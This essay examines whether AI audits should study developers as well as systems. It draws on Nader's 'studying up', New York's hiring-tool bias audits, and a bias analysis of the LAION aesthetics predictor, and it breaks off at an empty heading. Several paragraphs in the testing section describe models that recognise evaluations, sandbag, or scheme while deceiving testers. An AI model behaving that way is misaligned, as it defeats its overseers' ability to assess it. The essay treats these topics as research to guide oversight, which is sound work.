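# Studying up as an audit design: should AI audits examine the developer as well as the system?

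## Laura Nader's proposal to study the powerful

In an AI audit, examiners assess an AI system, or the company that built it, against stated criteria and report their judgement. Outside examiners have so far focused mostly on the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Outside examiners usually don't examine the people who chose the training data, set the release date and decided which warnings to act on. Whether an audit should include them depends on whether examining a developer reveals anything that tests of its product miss, and on whether outsiders can get enough access to find it.

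In 1972 Laura Nader, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, urged her colleagues to "study up" by researching the firms, agencies, owners and officials who hold power in a society. Anthropologists had mostly studied people with little power. Nader also worked through several problems that anyone auditing an AI company now faces, especially the difficulty of getting access.

In a system test, an examiner gives an AI model or product inputs and studies its outputs. Often the examiner has only black-box access, meaning they can use the system but cannot see its internals, training data or records. A developer audit examines the organisation's decisions, records, incentives, staff and controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use narrower categories. Their "model-level" audit checks, for instance,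 whether a filter reliably blocks harmful outputs. Their "system-level" audit, unlike the system test described above, examines the company's processes around the model, such as access controls and incident response. Their "governance-level" audit examines board oversight and who can stop a release. They judge that model-level work gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities but also goes out of date fastest. Governance changes slowly, so findings about it last longer.

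Ethnography, the anthropologist's method, is the close description of how a group acts and understands itself, usually based on long observation and interviews. Van Maanen and Kolb (1982), in *The Professional Apprentice*, call it the method for researchers who think the social world can be known only through the meanings people create as they interact. Its classic technique is participant observation, in which the researcher joins the group's daily life and writes down what happens. The result is never a plain transcript, and Nader (2011) asks whether ethnographers record what people say they do, how the ethnographer sees them living, or how they want the ethnographer to know them. Anyone interviewing an AI company's safety staff would have to ask the same question.

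### Three reasons for studying up

Nader did years of fieldwork among the Zapotec of Oaxaca, Mexico, before she turned to studying her own country. She joined Berkeley in 1960, the first woman on the tenure track in its anthropology department, as she recalled to De Lauri (2013), in *Think Like an Anthropologist*. She wrote the essay "Up the Anthropologist" in 1969, and it appeared in 1972 in Dell Hymes's edited collection *Reinventing Anthropology*. When she wrote it, Berkeley was a centre of student protest against the Vietnam War and faceless bureaucracies, including the university's own.

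Many of those students were indignant about the state of the world but were writing papers on subjects they felt nothing about. Nader's first reason for studying up was that she thought indignation could drive good research, since an angry student may ask a question that would not occur to a detached one. González and Stryker call this a new idea for the time in *On Studying Up, Down, and Sideways*, the introduction to a later book of studies that follow Nader's approach. It is the weakest of her three reasons as a basis for designing audits, because although anger is a good reason to start an investigation, it also gives the people being examined a reason to dispute whatever the examiner finds.

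The second reason, scientific adequacy, is much stronger. Anthropologists claimed to describe humankind, but they had written hundreds of studies of foragers and villagers and very little on corporations, government agencies or the rich. Nader proposed that researchers who ask why some people are poor should also ask why others are so affluent. She wondered why her colleagues cared more about "why peasants don't change than why the auto industry doesn't innovate", when the conservatism of a large industry probably matters more to the species than that of the peasantry.

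Nader gives the example of the American slum. A researcher who studies only the neighbourhood sees poverty and gangs, and is tempted to explain them by the residents' values. One who starts with the powerful finds that banks and insurers mark out districts where they will not lend or sell cover, and that landlords pay off or influence officials so that nobody enforces the building codes. Because a slum breaks those codes, Nader suggests that one could equally call it a product of white-collar crime. If she is right, researchers who study only the poor are liable to misunderstand even the poor, because they look for causes only among them.

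The point applies fairly directly to system tests. An evaluator with access only to a chatbot may find that it gives dangerous advice and describe the fault closely, yet still not know whether it came from an oversight in the data or from a choice somebody knowingly made. The difference may be small for repairing this one product, but it matters a good deal to anyone asking whether the next product will have the same fault.

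Nader's third reason was democratic relevance. She argued that most Americans know too little about the institutions that most affect their lives, and do not know how to deal with them. Citizens cannot use or correct an agency when they have no idea how it works. She therefore wanted anthropologists to describe the bureaucracy and its culture, and to write their ethnographies for the "natives", in this case the people living under it.

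### The vertical slice

Nader wrote of studying up, down and sideways, as the problem required, and held that research on the powerful would make research on everyone else necessary too. The anthropologist George Marcus read her proposal as a call to study elites, and disliked the suggestion of "getting the goods" on them. González and Stryker think that he and others misread her.

Nader calls the resulting design the vertical slice. The researcher picks a problem and follows it through every level of power, from the people who make a decision to those who live with it. Her 1972 essay uses the example of family life. Some scholars at the time blamed poverty on a pattern of family life that poor people supposedly passed down to their children. Nader answered that researchers could not tell cause from effect by studying only poor families. They would also have to compare families across classes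 and look at employment and other outside forces.

Nader developed the idea of the slice in a 1980 article on children. One of its cases, as González and Stryker tell it, is a highly flammable children's shirt. A study of the home would find the shirt and the parent who bought it. To explain why such a shirt was on sale, a researcher would have to look at the manufacturer, lobbyists in Washington and the regulations they had an interest in. The researcher builds the slice by adding these links one at a time, and can check each one.

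Nader later applied the method in full in *Controlling Processes* (1997), which studies how Americans came to prefer mediation to lawsuits. She began near the top, at a 1976 conference on legal reform in St Paul, Minnesota, to which Chief Justice Warren Burger had invited her. Speakers there praised harmony and efficiency and proposed new tribunals that would take cases away from the courts. She found "almost no hard data" in the rhetoric of the movement that followed. She then traced the idea down to family disputes in states that made mediation compulsory, workplaces where managers pressed unions to cooperate, and reservations where negotiators from Washington presented the storage of nuclear waste to American Indians as a gain for both sides. She argues that talk of harmony quietly moved power away from people with grievances. She makes a good case that the same idea turned up at every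 level. The method has more difficulty showing how much each level caused the next, so an auditor would need more evidence to assign responsibility.

Applied to an AI audit, Nader's slice would require examiners to connect a decision by the developer's leadership to a behaviour of the system, and that behaviour to somebody it affects. An audit that examined only the leadership would fail this standard, as would one that tested only the product.

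### An air pollution agency and a complaints office

Nader's evidence that studying the powerful was practical came largely from her students. In one project, students studied the agency responsible for controlling air pollution in the San Francisco Bay Area much as an anthropologist studies a village, asking who had access to it and how it worked. They found that industry had the best access, even though the agency was supposed to police those same firms. When the agency did catch a violation, it handled the notice like a parking ticket, which is a routine charge for a single offense that the driver can settle without any inquiry into why the offense keeps happening.

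Instruments downwind of a refinery are indispensable for measuring what comes out of the chimney, but they cannot show that the regulator has turned its penalties into paperwork. The students did not need secret files to learn this, because they were asking about routines that the staff had little reason to think remarkable.

David Serber, another of Nader's students, studied how staff in the complaints office of the California insurance department handled complaints from policyholders. The department supervised insurers, and members of the public could turn to the office for help with disputed claims. Serber's work became the chapter "Resolution or Rhetoric" in *No Access to Law*, the 1980 book on consumer complaints that Nader edited.

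The law professor Bryant Garth reviewed that book in *How Consumer Remedies Fail* (1983), and his account gives the best idea of what the approach yielded over a decade. The core of the book is nine studies of organisations that handle complaints. The researchers had expected to find that the system worked, but they concluded that it didn't, and government agencies were among the organisations that fell short. A Philadelphia congressman's office dealt with about 700 complaints a week but brought about no lasting change. The Better Business Bureau, which called itself the voice of the people in the marketplace, depended on businesses for money and goodwill, and this limited its help to customers. In Washington, D.C., one of the researchers compared an easy-credit shop, an antipoverty centre and a mayor's committee. Their aims and commitment to consumers differed, but low-income people got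 much the same poor results from all three.

The last comparison is the most relevant to AI audits, because the better-intentioned offices should have done better if bad management had been the problem. Nader and her co-author Christopher Shugart came to think that the problem was who controlled the complaint handlers, and that many of these bodies served the companies well by calming people down. "Cooling out is best performed by third parties", they wrote, because a customer would suspect the company itself of manipulating him. Third-party audits of AI companies could have the same problem, since an outside examiner who depends on the company may reassure the public without changing anything.

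Garth admired the detail but had two complaints. The studies show what happens to consumers who reach one of these institutions but omit what everyone else with a grievance does, leaving a gap at the lower end of the slice. He also thought the proposed remedies failed by the studies' own analysis, so an accurate description of the institutions had not given the researchers a way to change them. They wanted a right to counsel, more class actions and money for independent consumer groups. But if the problem was the power of business, it would obstruct lawyers and lawsuits too. San Francisco Consumer Action, the group that had served consumers best, had already stopped handling complaints by early 1980 for lack of funds.

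### Four obstacles

Nader expected resistance, and she went through four objections that she had met: access, attitudes, ethics and methodology.

The most common objection was that the powerful are hard to reach. They do not want researchers near them, they are busy and scattered over many places, and studying them may be dangerous. Nader replied that all of this was true of peoples anthropologists had studied elsewhere. Fieldworkers had won the trust of some very hostile communities, and she found it odd that they should be timid at home. She said nobody had adequately tested whether access is harder to get when studying "up" than anywhere else.

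In *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, Daniel Souleles (2018) describes his research on private equity investors, who buy whole companies mostly with borrowed money or money entrusted to them. He wanted to know why they buy, manage and sell companies as they do. He phoned or emailed a hundred firms in New York and asked to watch them work. Most never replied, two showed some interest and then stopped replying, and none let him in. He made more progress at an industry conference, where the organisers halved the advertised price of about $400 after he told them he had little money. He left with a dozen business cards, and the event eventually led him to fourteen informants. Over two years he held 103 interviews with 83 people and attended sixteen conferences and other events.

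Souleles's results support about half of Nader's claim. Being refused entry did not end his research, but the offices and boardrooms stayed closed to him. He argues that the people inside deliberately arrange things so that the only advertised way to reach them is through secretaries and e-mail addresses, which let them ignore nearly everyone. One investor's assistant began looking for a date in January 2014 and was still asking for new ones in mid-May. Villagers can also refuse an anthropologist, but they have no staff to do it for them. Souleles adds that, as a white man from Columbia University wearing a suit, he could pass for a job-seeker. Other ethnographers of finance whom he discusses got in through a family friend or by taking a job at a bank. Judging by private equity, access to the powerful looks harder than Nader allowed, at least for a researcher who wants to watch people make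 decisions. It also depends too much on luck and connections for an audit, which other examiners should be able to repeat.

Another defence of Nader is that lack of access to closed meetings matters less than people think. *Power in Plain Sight* (2011), an anthropologist's post on the group blog Savage Minds, draws on research among elites who were promoting plans that included an Olympic stadium on the west side of New York. They dissembled about details, such as whether part of the project would need public funding, but were quite open about what they were doing overall. The anthropologist argues that people so sure of being right have little need to hide. This is encouraging for an ethnographer studying a world-view, but it should be less so for an auditor, who mostly has to check the kind of details these elites dissembled about.

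The attitudes Nader meant were those of anthropologists themselves. They preferred the underdog, they thought of fieldwork as something done abroad, and many believed that a scientist should stand apart from the politics of her own society. Nader answered this last belief by writing that findings may ideally be value-free, but "certainly the choice of subject for scientific inquiry is not". A scholar who studies hunter-gatherers rather than an investment bank has made such a choice, even if she doesn't notice it. People who work in AI assurance may also choose their subjects partly out of habit. Gomez and colleagues find that developers commission outside tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, but they see little evidence that the checking extends to company-wide governance. Access is surely part of the cause, and the testers' training probably contributes too.

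Nader thought that people were confusing the ethics of studying private lives with the ethics of studying public conduct. An anthropologist in a foreign village is a guest among people whose private lives deserve protection, but she saw no reason to apply the same rules unchanged to organisations whose conduct affects the public. The distinction is sound for an agency's enforcement record or a company's safety policy. It is harder to apply to an employee who explains how things really work and has a job to lose. Souleles promised confidentiality to the people he interviewed, as do most researchers who study up, so readers often cannot check who said what.

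The most serious objection was methodological, because anthropologists defined themselves by participant observation, and a bank can refuse to allow it. Nader advised researchers to give up the method when it did not fit the problem. They could interview people, formally or informally, in person or by telephone. They could read public relations material to learn how an organisation wishes to appear, though it is poor evidence of what the organisation does. They could use internal documents, if someone would provide them, to learn about its structure and flow of work, and memoirs to learn how insiders remember events or want others to remember them. Nader also wanted researchers to record how they themselves were treated, because being sent from desk to desk, for example, shows how the organisation deals with outsiders.

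The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists at a laboratory where security law forbade him to watch 8,000 employees at work. In 1997 he argued that researchers who study up may have to abandon participant observation or at least make it less central. He proposed "polymorphous engagement", meaning research across several sites, some of them virtual. *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping* (1998) agrees that many questions about elites and complex multinational organisations require such strategies. Researchers who have since studied up in AI have relied on much the same approach.

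Nader got her closest access by invitation, when she sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on nuclear and alternative energy in the 1970s. She later published what she had observed of her fellow members. González and Stryker quote her as finding "an absolute taboo on the word solar" among the physicists and engineers. One risk specialist reasoned that if cars and household appliances became safer, the country could tolerate a nuclear disaster. Because she was in the room, Nader could notice which options the experts were unwilling to discuss, which a reader of the committee's findings would not see.

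### Description for citizens, judgement for a client

An auditor could use all of these methods and still have a different job from Nader's. She set out to describe an institution so that citizens could understand it and deal with it. She had no client, and the people she described had no say over what she published. An auditor must report how far a company meets set criteria, which Brundage and colleagues list as the company's own claims and safety policies, the regulations that apply to it and its industry's best practice. The full report goes to executives and the board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as answering directly to the board.

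An auditor with a contract can ask for governance records and staff interviews that Souleles could never have obtained, and a few AI companies now let in outside assessors on agreed terms. The company can correct errors of fact before the report is final. An ethnographer depends on what people choose to tell her, but she can pursue questions outside the terms of reference, including whether the criteria are any good. The students at the air pollution agency would have learned much less if their task had been to confirm that the agency issued its violation notices correctly.

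Working for the institution can also change the purpose of the research. González and Stryker criticise anthropologists who used "studying up" to help organisations such as General Motors and the Department of Defense run more efficiently. They regard this as the opposite of what Nader intended. An auditor paid by the company can likewise be suspected of serving its interests, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and urgently seek other sources of pay.

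Even Nader's own work does not fully separate describing from judging. *No Access to Law* judges the complaint offices it studies against an ideal system that would settle grievances quickly and fairly, expose patterns of abuse and prevent similar complaints. Nader chose these criteria herself, with the complainants in mind, and no department store or state agency had agreed to them beforehand.

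## What tests of the finished system can show

A system test, like Nader's study of complaint offices, starts with someone choosing criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages in a typical audit of an AI system. The examiner decides which harm to look for and who might suffer it, states the standard the system should meet, measures its performance, and takes the result to people who can act on it.

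In the measuring stage, an examiner can write the inputs herself. She might send a hiring tool two copies of the same résumé with different names. If the scores differ, the name is the likely cause. She can also collect records of the system's real use and compare outcomes for different groups of people. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly use invented inputs, either a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark) or attempts by people to get the model past its safeguards (red-teaming). The examiner then compares the outputs with a threshold, with an earlier model's outputs, or with what people can do without the system. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so she has to repeat each input before she treats a difference as real.

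A harmful output proves that the system can produce it, but finding none proves much less, because the result depends on how hard and how skilfully the examiner looked. Brundage and colleagues note that red-teaming is only as good as the people doing it. Benchmark scores can also mislead, because the questions may have been in the model's training data or may not measure the ability the benchmark is named for.

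### New York's impact ratio

New York City requires one kind of system test by law. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), call the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. They prefer the term "disparate impact" audits, because the auditors measure only whether outcomes differ between groups, and only for race and gender.

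The central figure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool passes 80 of the men and 56 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Federal agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio under 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This is known as the "four-fifths rule", though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main such agency, describes it as "merely a rule of thumb". In this example, eight more women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80.

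Local Law 144 sets no minimum passing ratio, whether four-fifths or any other. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its official answers to employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 must publish it but can keep using the tool under this law. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a separate city body, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints. Local Law 144 also leaves out the developer almost entirely. The employer using the tool, rather than the vendor that built it, is responsible for having it audited.

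Some tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide large differences among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, and the ratio is 0.33.

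### The published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law up to early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, much of it automated, according to an industry report. The gap is suspicious, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that it did not apply. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

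Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier examined 13 reports and found that 96% of the 386 ratios in them were above 0.80. The two results are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. The 13 reports average about 30 ratios each, so if 4% are low, the average report has slightly more than one low ratio. A vendor and a critic could therefore each quote an accurate figure and give readers opposite impressions.

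Missing information makes both figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many such applicants there were and exclude them from the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, the group's lowest possible selection rate is the number selected divided by (the number who applied + x), and its highest is (the number selected + x) divided by (the number who applied + x).

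In the invented example, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 56 ÷ 250, or 22.4%, and their impact ratio 0.56. If it passed them all, the rate would be 106 ÷ 250, or 42.4%, and the ratio 1.06. The actual disparity could therefore be much worse than the reported ratio of 0.70, or there could be none. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. They concede that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants instead resembled the known ones, the share was 28%. The city forbids auditors to fill the gap by estimating applicants' race or sex.

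The data behind the ratios also varied in quality. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. The city set no requirements for test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores can't show how the tool treats anyone. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, even if those employers were filling different kinds of jobs. Readers of an employer's audit often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

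The law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible to serve as the comparison. Companies were not always cautious in interpreting such results. In a public version of its audit that did not report how many applicants each group contained, one vendor wrote that the audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

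The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

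The department accepted most of the recommendations, and said it would interview people and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, the department has gained money, staff and a research division since the period the Comptroller examined, and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority under a new commissioner.

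Much of this is the fault of one law and the people who ran it, so not all of it counts against system tests in general. A better law could fix a fair amount by requiring real data, a public register and someone to check the calculations.

### The case for testing alone

An AI system harms people through what it does. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is no better off because the vendor has an ethics board, and one whom it treats fairly has little reason to care how disorganized the vendor is. The Washington comparison in *No Access to Law* supports this view, since the researcher judged the three offices by their results. Judging them by their commitment to consumers would have produced a different and incorrect ranking.

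Tests also have the advantage that other people can repeat them, which isn't possible with Souleles's interviews. If an examiner publishes her inputs and scoring method, a sceptic can run the same test. Gerchick and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone who doubts the 53% can recalculate it.

Perhaps the main attraction of testing a public product, for an outsider, is that it requires no trust in the company. An examiner with an ordinary account does not have to persuade anyone to meet her, and the company's lawyers cannot coach the system on how to answer her. Testers with early access have also prompted repairs. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them.

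A product's outputs can sometimes reveal how a company designed it, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically considered patients above a certain score for the programme. Black patients at the cut-off had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

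The researchers traced this to the developer's choice to use the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an algorithm could predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

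This is the best evidence that examiners can learn about a design decision without interviewing the designers, but it took far more than black-box access. The team had the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital, including their scores, diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew which data went into the algorithm and what it was built to predict. Someone who could only enter imaginary patients into the product would have seen the scores change but had no real illnesses or costs to compare them with. Most of this material came from a customer of the developer. In audits of other systems, a customer such as a hospital or an employer may also hold the necessary records and have less reason than the developer to refuse.

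Obermeyer and colleagues could identify what the algorithm predicted and explain why that disadvantaged Black patients, but they could not tell from patient records who had chosen to predict cost or whether a colleague had objected. They hardly needed to know this to repair the algorithm. They later worked with the developer, and a version that predicted a combination of cost and health reduced the disparity by 84% in the developer's national data.

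### Choices and models that a test misses

Not knowing which decision caused a disparity matters more when there are several plausible causes and no study like Obermeyer's has traced them. The invented ratio of 0.70 could have arisen because the vendor trained its tool on an employer's past hiring, in which managers had favoured men. It could equally have arisen because the employer set the passing score too high, against the vendor's advice, or because a product manager saw the disparity before launch and decided it was acceptable. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and only in the last case did somebody know about the disparity. Gerchick and colleagues, whose own work is entirely about test results, recommend that published audits also include who reviewed the findings and how the company makes decisions about algorithmic bias.

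A regulator can demand a better ratio without knowing whose fault the current one is, which suits a city that cares more about fair hiring tools than about assigning blame. But this requires a fixed standard and someone to enforce it, and Local Law 144 has had no such standard and little enforcement. It also works only for harms that someone has thought to measure. Nearly all of the law's auditors calculated ratios only for race and sex, although applicants also face discrimination over disability, pregnancy and age.

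Another gap is that even thorough tests of the public product reveal little about models the public can't use. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may keep a dangerous system for its own staff, or offer selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. An examiner could test an internal model if the company handed it over, but she would first have to learn from the company's records or employees that it existed.

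Timing also limits these tests. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and release the final one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent anything an earlier copy did, and the finished model may behave differently from the copy that caused the problem.

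Testing earlier and more often would shrink this gap without any study of the company's staff. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing at intervals over a system's whole life. It would test a model when it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training, and again after major updates or when outside developments let users get more out of it. But the company would have to tell testers what it is training and give them access before the work is finished, so testers would lose the advantage of not having to trust anyone.

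Apollo Research would go further and have outsiders review the training runs themselves. The reviewers would examine sensitive internal material but publish only a conclusion, which would support the developer's claims without revealing its secrets. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a visitor could learn, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while concealing them, takes skills that developers don't learn by building models. An outside group could concentrate those skills and use them at several companies, provided that reviews became normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative developer.

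Apollo is an evaluator that could expect to be asked to do such reviews, so it has an interest here, but its point about timing is still valid. The claim that outsiders could detect scheming from training records better than the developer's own staff needs evidence from actual reviews.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness, and warns that a model that can both recognise a test and deceive its testers could look harmless under examination and act otherwise in use. This weakens the argument that an examiner needs only to observe behaviour, because the model may behave that way only in front of examiners. Repeating the test also becomes a weaker safeguard, since a model that recognises it could pass every time.

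Much of what researchers know about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, makes this point in *Evaluation Awareness* and worries that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Outsiders often cannot see models' reasoning even now. IAPS finds that leading evaluators, including Apollo and the American government's testing centre, lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Some outsiders get less than a week with a model before release, or no time at all, while a few assessments run for more than 20 working days.

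Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. That would help them detect a model that behaves well only under test. It would not show them that the product manager accepted a disparity, or why the company agreed to release the model, because nothing inside the model records those decisions. Calls for "more access" often fail to distinguish access to the model from access to information about the company's decisions.

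### How outsiders test AI companies' models

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of the most advanced AI models as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only black-box access. A few government institutes had tried deeper assessments, such as reading internal documents or a model's written reasoning. Assessments were generally done once, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators to test them again. This limits how far anyone can repeat a test, since the same inputs sent three months later may reach what is effectively a different product.

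The evaluators mostly measured what models could do and, increasingly, what they tended to do, such as deceive. They paid less attention to companies' risk management, safety culture, and controls on the wider product. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Published accounts were also incomplete. Companies sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, so it is hard for readers to ask the testers what they were allowed to do.

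Several people behind this survey work for organisations that do such assessments, so they know the terms first-hand but also have an interest in arguing for better ones. They want audits of whole companies. The survey is a year old, and since then at least one developer has agreed to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company. Still, the survey describes an industry in which outsiders mostly did the kind of examination that is hardest for a company to prevent.

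Academic researchers had made a similar choice earlier. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by what the researchers had examined. One group covers audits of products, the models behind them and the algorithms used to build those models, which the team combined because researchers study them by similar methods. Another covers audits of the datasets that developers use to train or test models. A third, which the team added while sorting, covers "ecosystem" audits of the communities and surroundings that a system affects or depends on. In one of these, researchers held workshops about child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. The remaining papers propose auditing methods or criticise existing ones.

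None of these categories is specifically for studies of the company that made the system. An ecosystem audit could include one, but the workshops focused on people who use an algorithm or are affected by its results, who are in the lower part of the slice in Nader's terms. The team searched mainly computing conferences and left out journals in sociology and economics, where a study of a technology company's staff might well have appeared. Its categories are therefore better evidence of what computer scientists understood by an audit than of what researchers in all fields had done.

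Birhane and colleagues also found that only some audits led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign or a new policy. Auditors without a contract with the company struggled to get the information they needed, and some had to examine a substitute. Researchers studying Proctorio, which monitors students during online exams, tested the open-source software it was built on. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so researchers often audited public datasets instead and tried to generalise from them to the industry.

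## What public records show about how a system was made

Developers who work in the open announce releases, upload data, record explanatory videos and answer volunteers' questions in chat groups. Researchers can often study all of this without asking permission. Reconstructing what people did from records like these is called trace ethnography. Nader had already told researchers to use documents when they could not watch people at work. The records of an open AI project can be better than the public relations material she listed, because the people who wrote them were often talking to collaborators.

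In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) applied both a system test and a trace ethnography to the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, so readers can compare what each method found. The predictor scores a picture from 1 to 10 to estimate how much people would like it. LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded in 2021 to make open datasets and models. It had collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, and it used the predictor to select those with high scores. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selected images. Other developers have used the predictor to filter their own training data or to grade the pictures their models produce, so a bias in its scores can affect many models.

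### Which pictures scored well

LAION released the English-captioned pictures in sets by score. The loosest set holds about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5. The strictest holds about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, or roughly one in 1,900 of the larger set. Researchers often use the strictest set to refine image generators, so Taylor and colleagues used 6.5 as their cutoff. They found the same biases when they counted the artworks that scored at least 6.

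To study the captions, they calculated the pointwise mutual information for words that refer to groups of people. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's share of captions in the strict set to its share in the whole collection. Zero means the word turns up as often as chance would predict. A negative figure means the filter removes captions with that word more often than others.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest figure of all the terms, and appeared in 15,706 captions in the strict set. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were more likely to drop out, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to stay in. Because the figure is relative, terms with the same figure can appear in very different numbers of captions. "White" and the variants of "Latino" both had a figure of −0.95, but "White" appeared in 9,617 captions in the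 strict set and the variants of "Latino" in 26. "Transgender" appeared in nine and "non-binary" in none.

Captions are an imperfect guide to pictures, however. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention that a person is white when they caption a photograph. The word "woman" may also appear more often in captions for certain kinds of picture, such as studio portraits, which could score well for other reasons. The caption test shows what the filter let through, but not which features of the pictures raised their scores.

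The team next ran the predictor on some 330,000 artworks from two collections. The larger consists of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 of them reached 6.5. These figures from Taylor and colleagues cover seven of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
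| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Of the 177 high scorers, 60 are Japanese woodblock prints, and 55 are by two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige. Most of the rest are oil paintings, watercolours and photographs by Western artists. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", in which white Western taste is the standard for good art.

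The museum figures are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. The Greek and Roman department has the lowest median score of all 19, although its art is clearly Western. European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly, with one high score among 37,709 images. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects regardless of origin, and the African and Oceanian collections probably contain far more objects than flat pictures. The paper acknowledges that this may be part of the explanation. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings from different cultures.

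The second collection, WikiArt, comes closer to doing that, though only within one tradition. It has 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Realistic pictures scored very well. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 reached 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Dalí's 479 works or the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name than "aesthetics" for what the predictor measures, and the WikiArt scores are strong evidence for this.

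### How Schuhmann built the predictor

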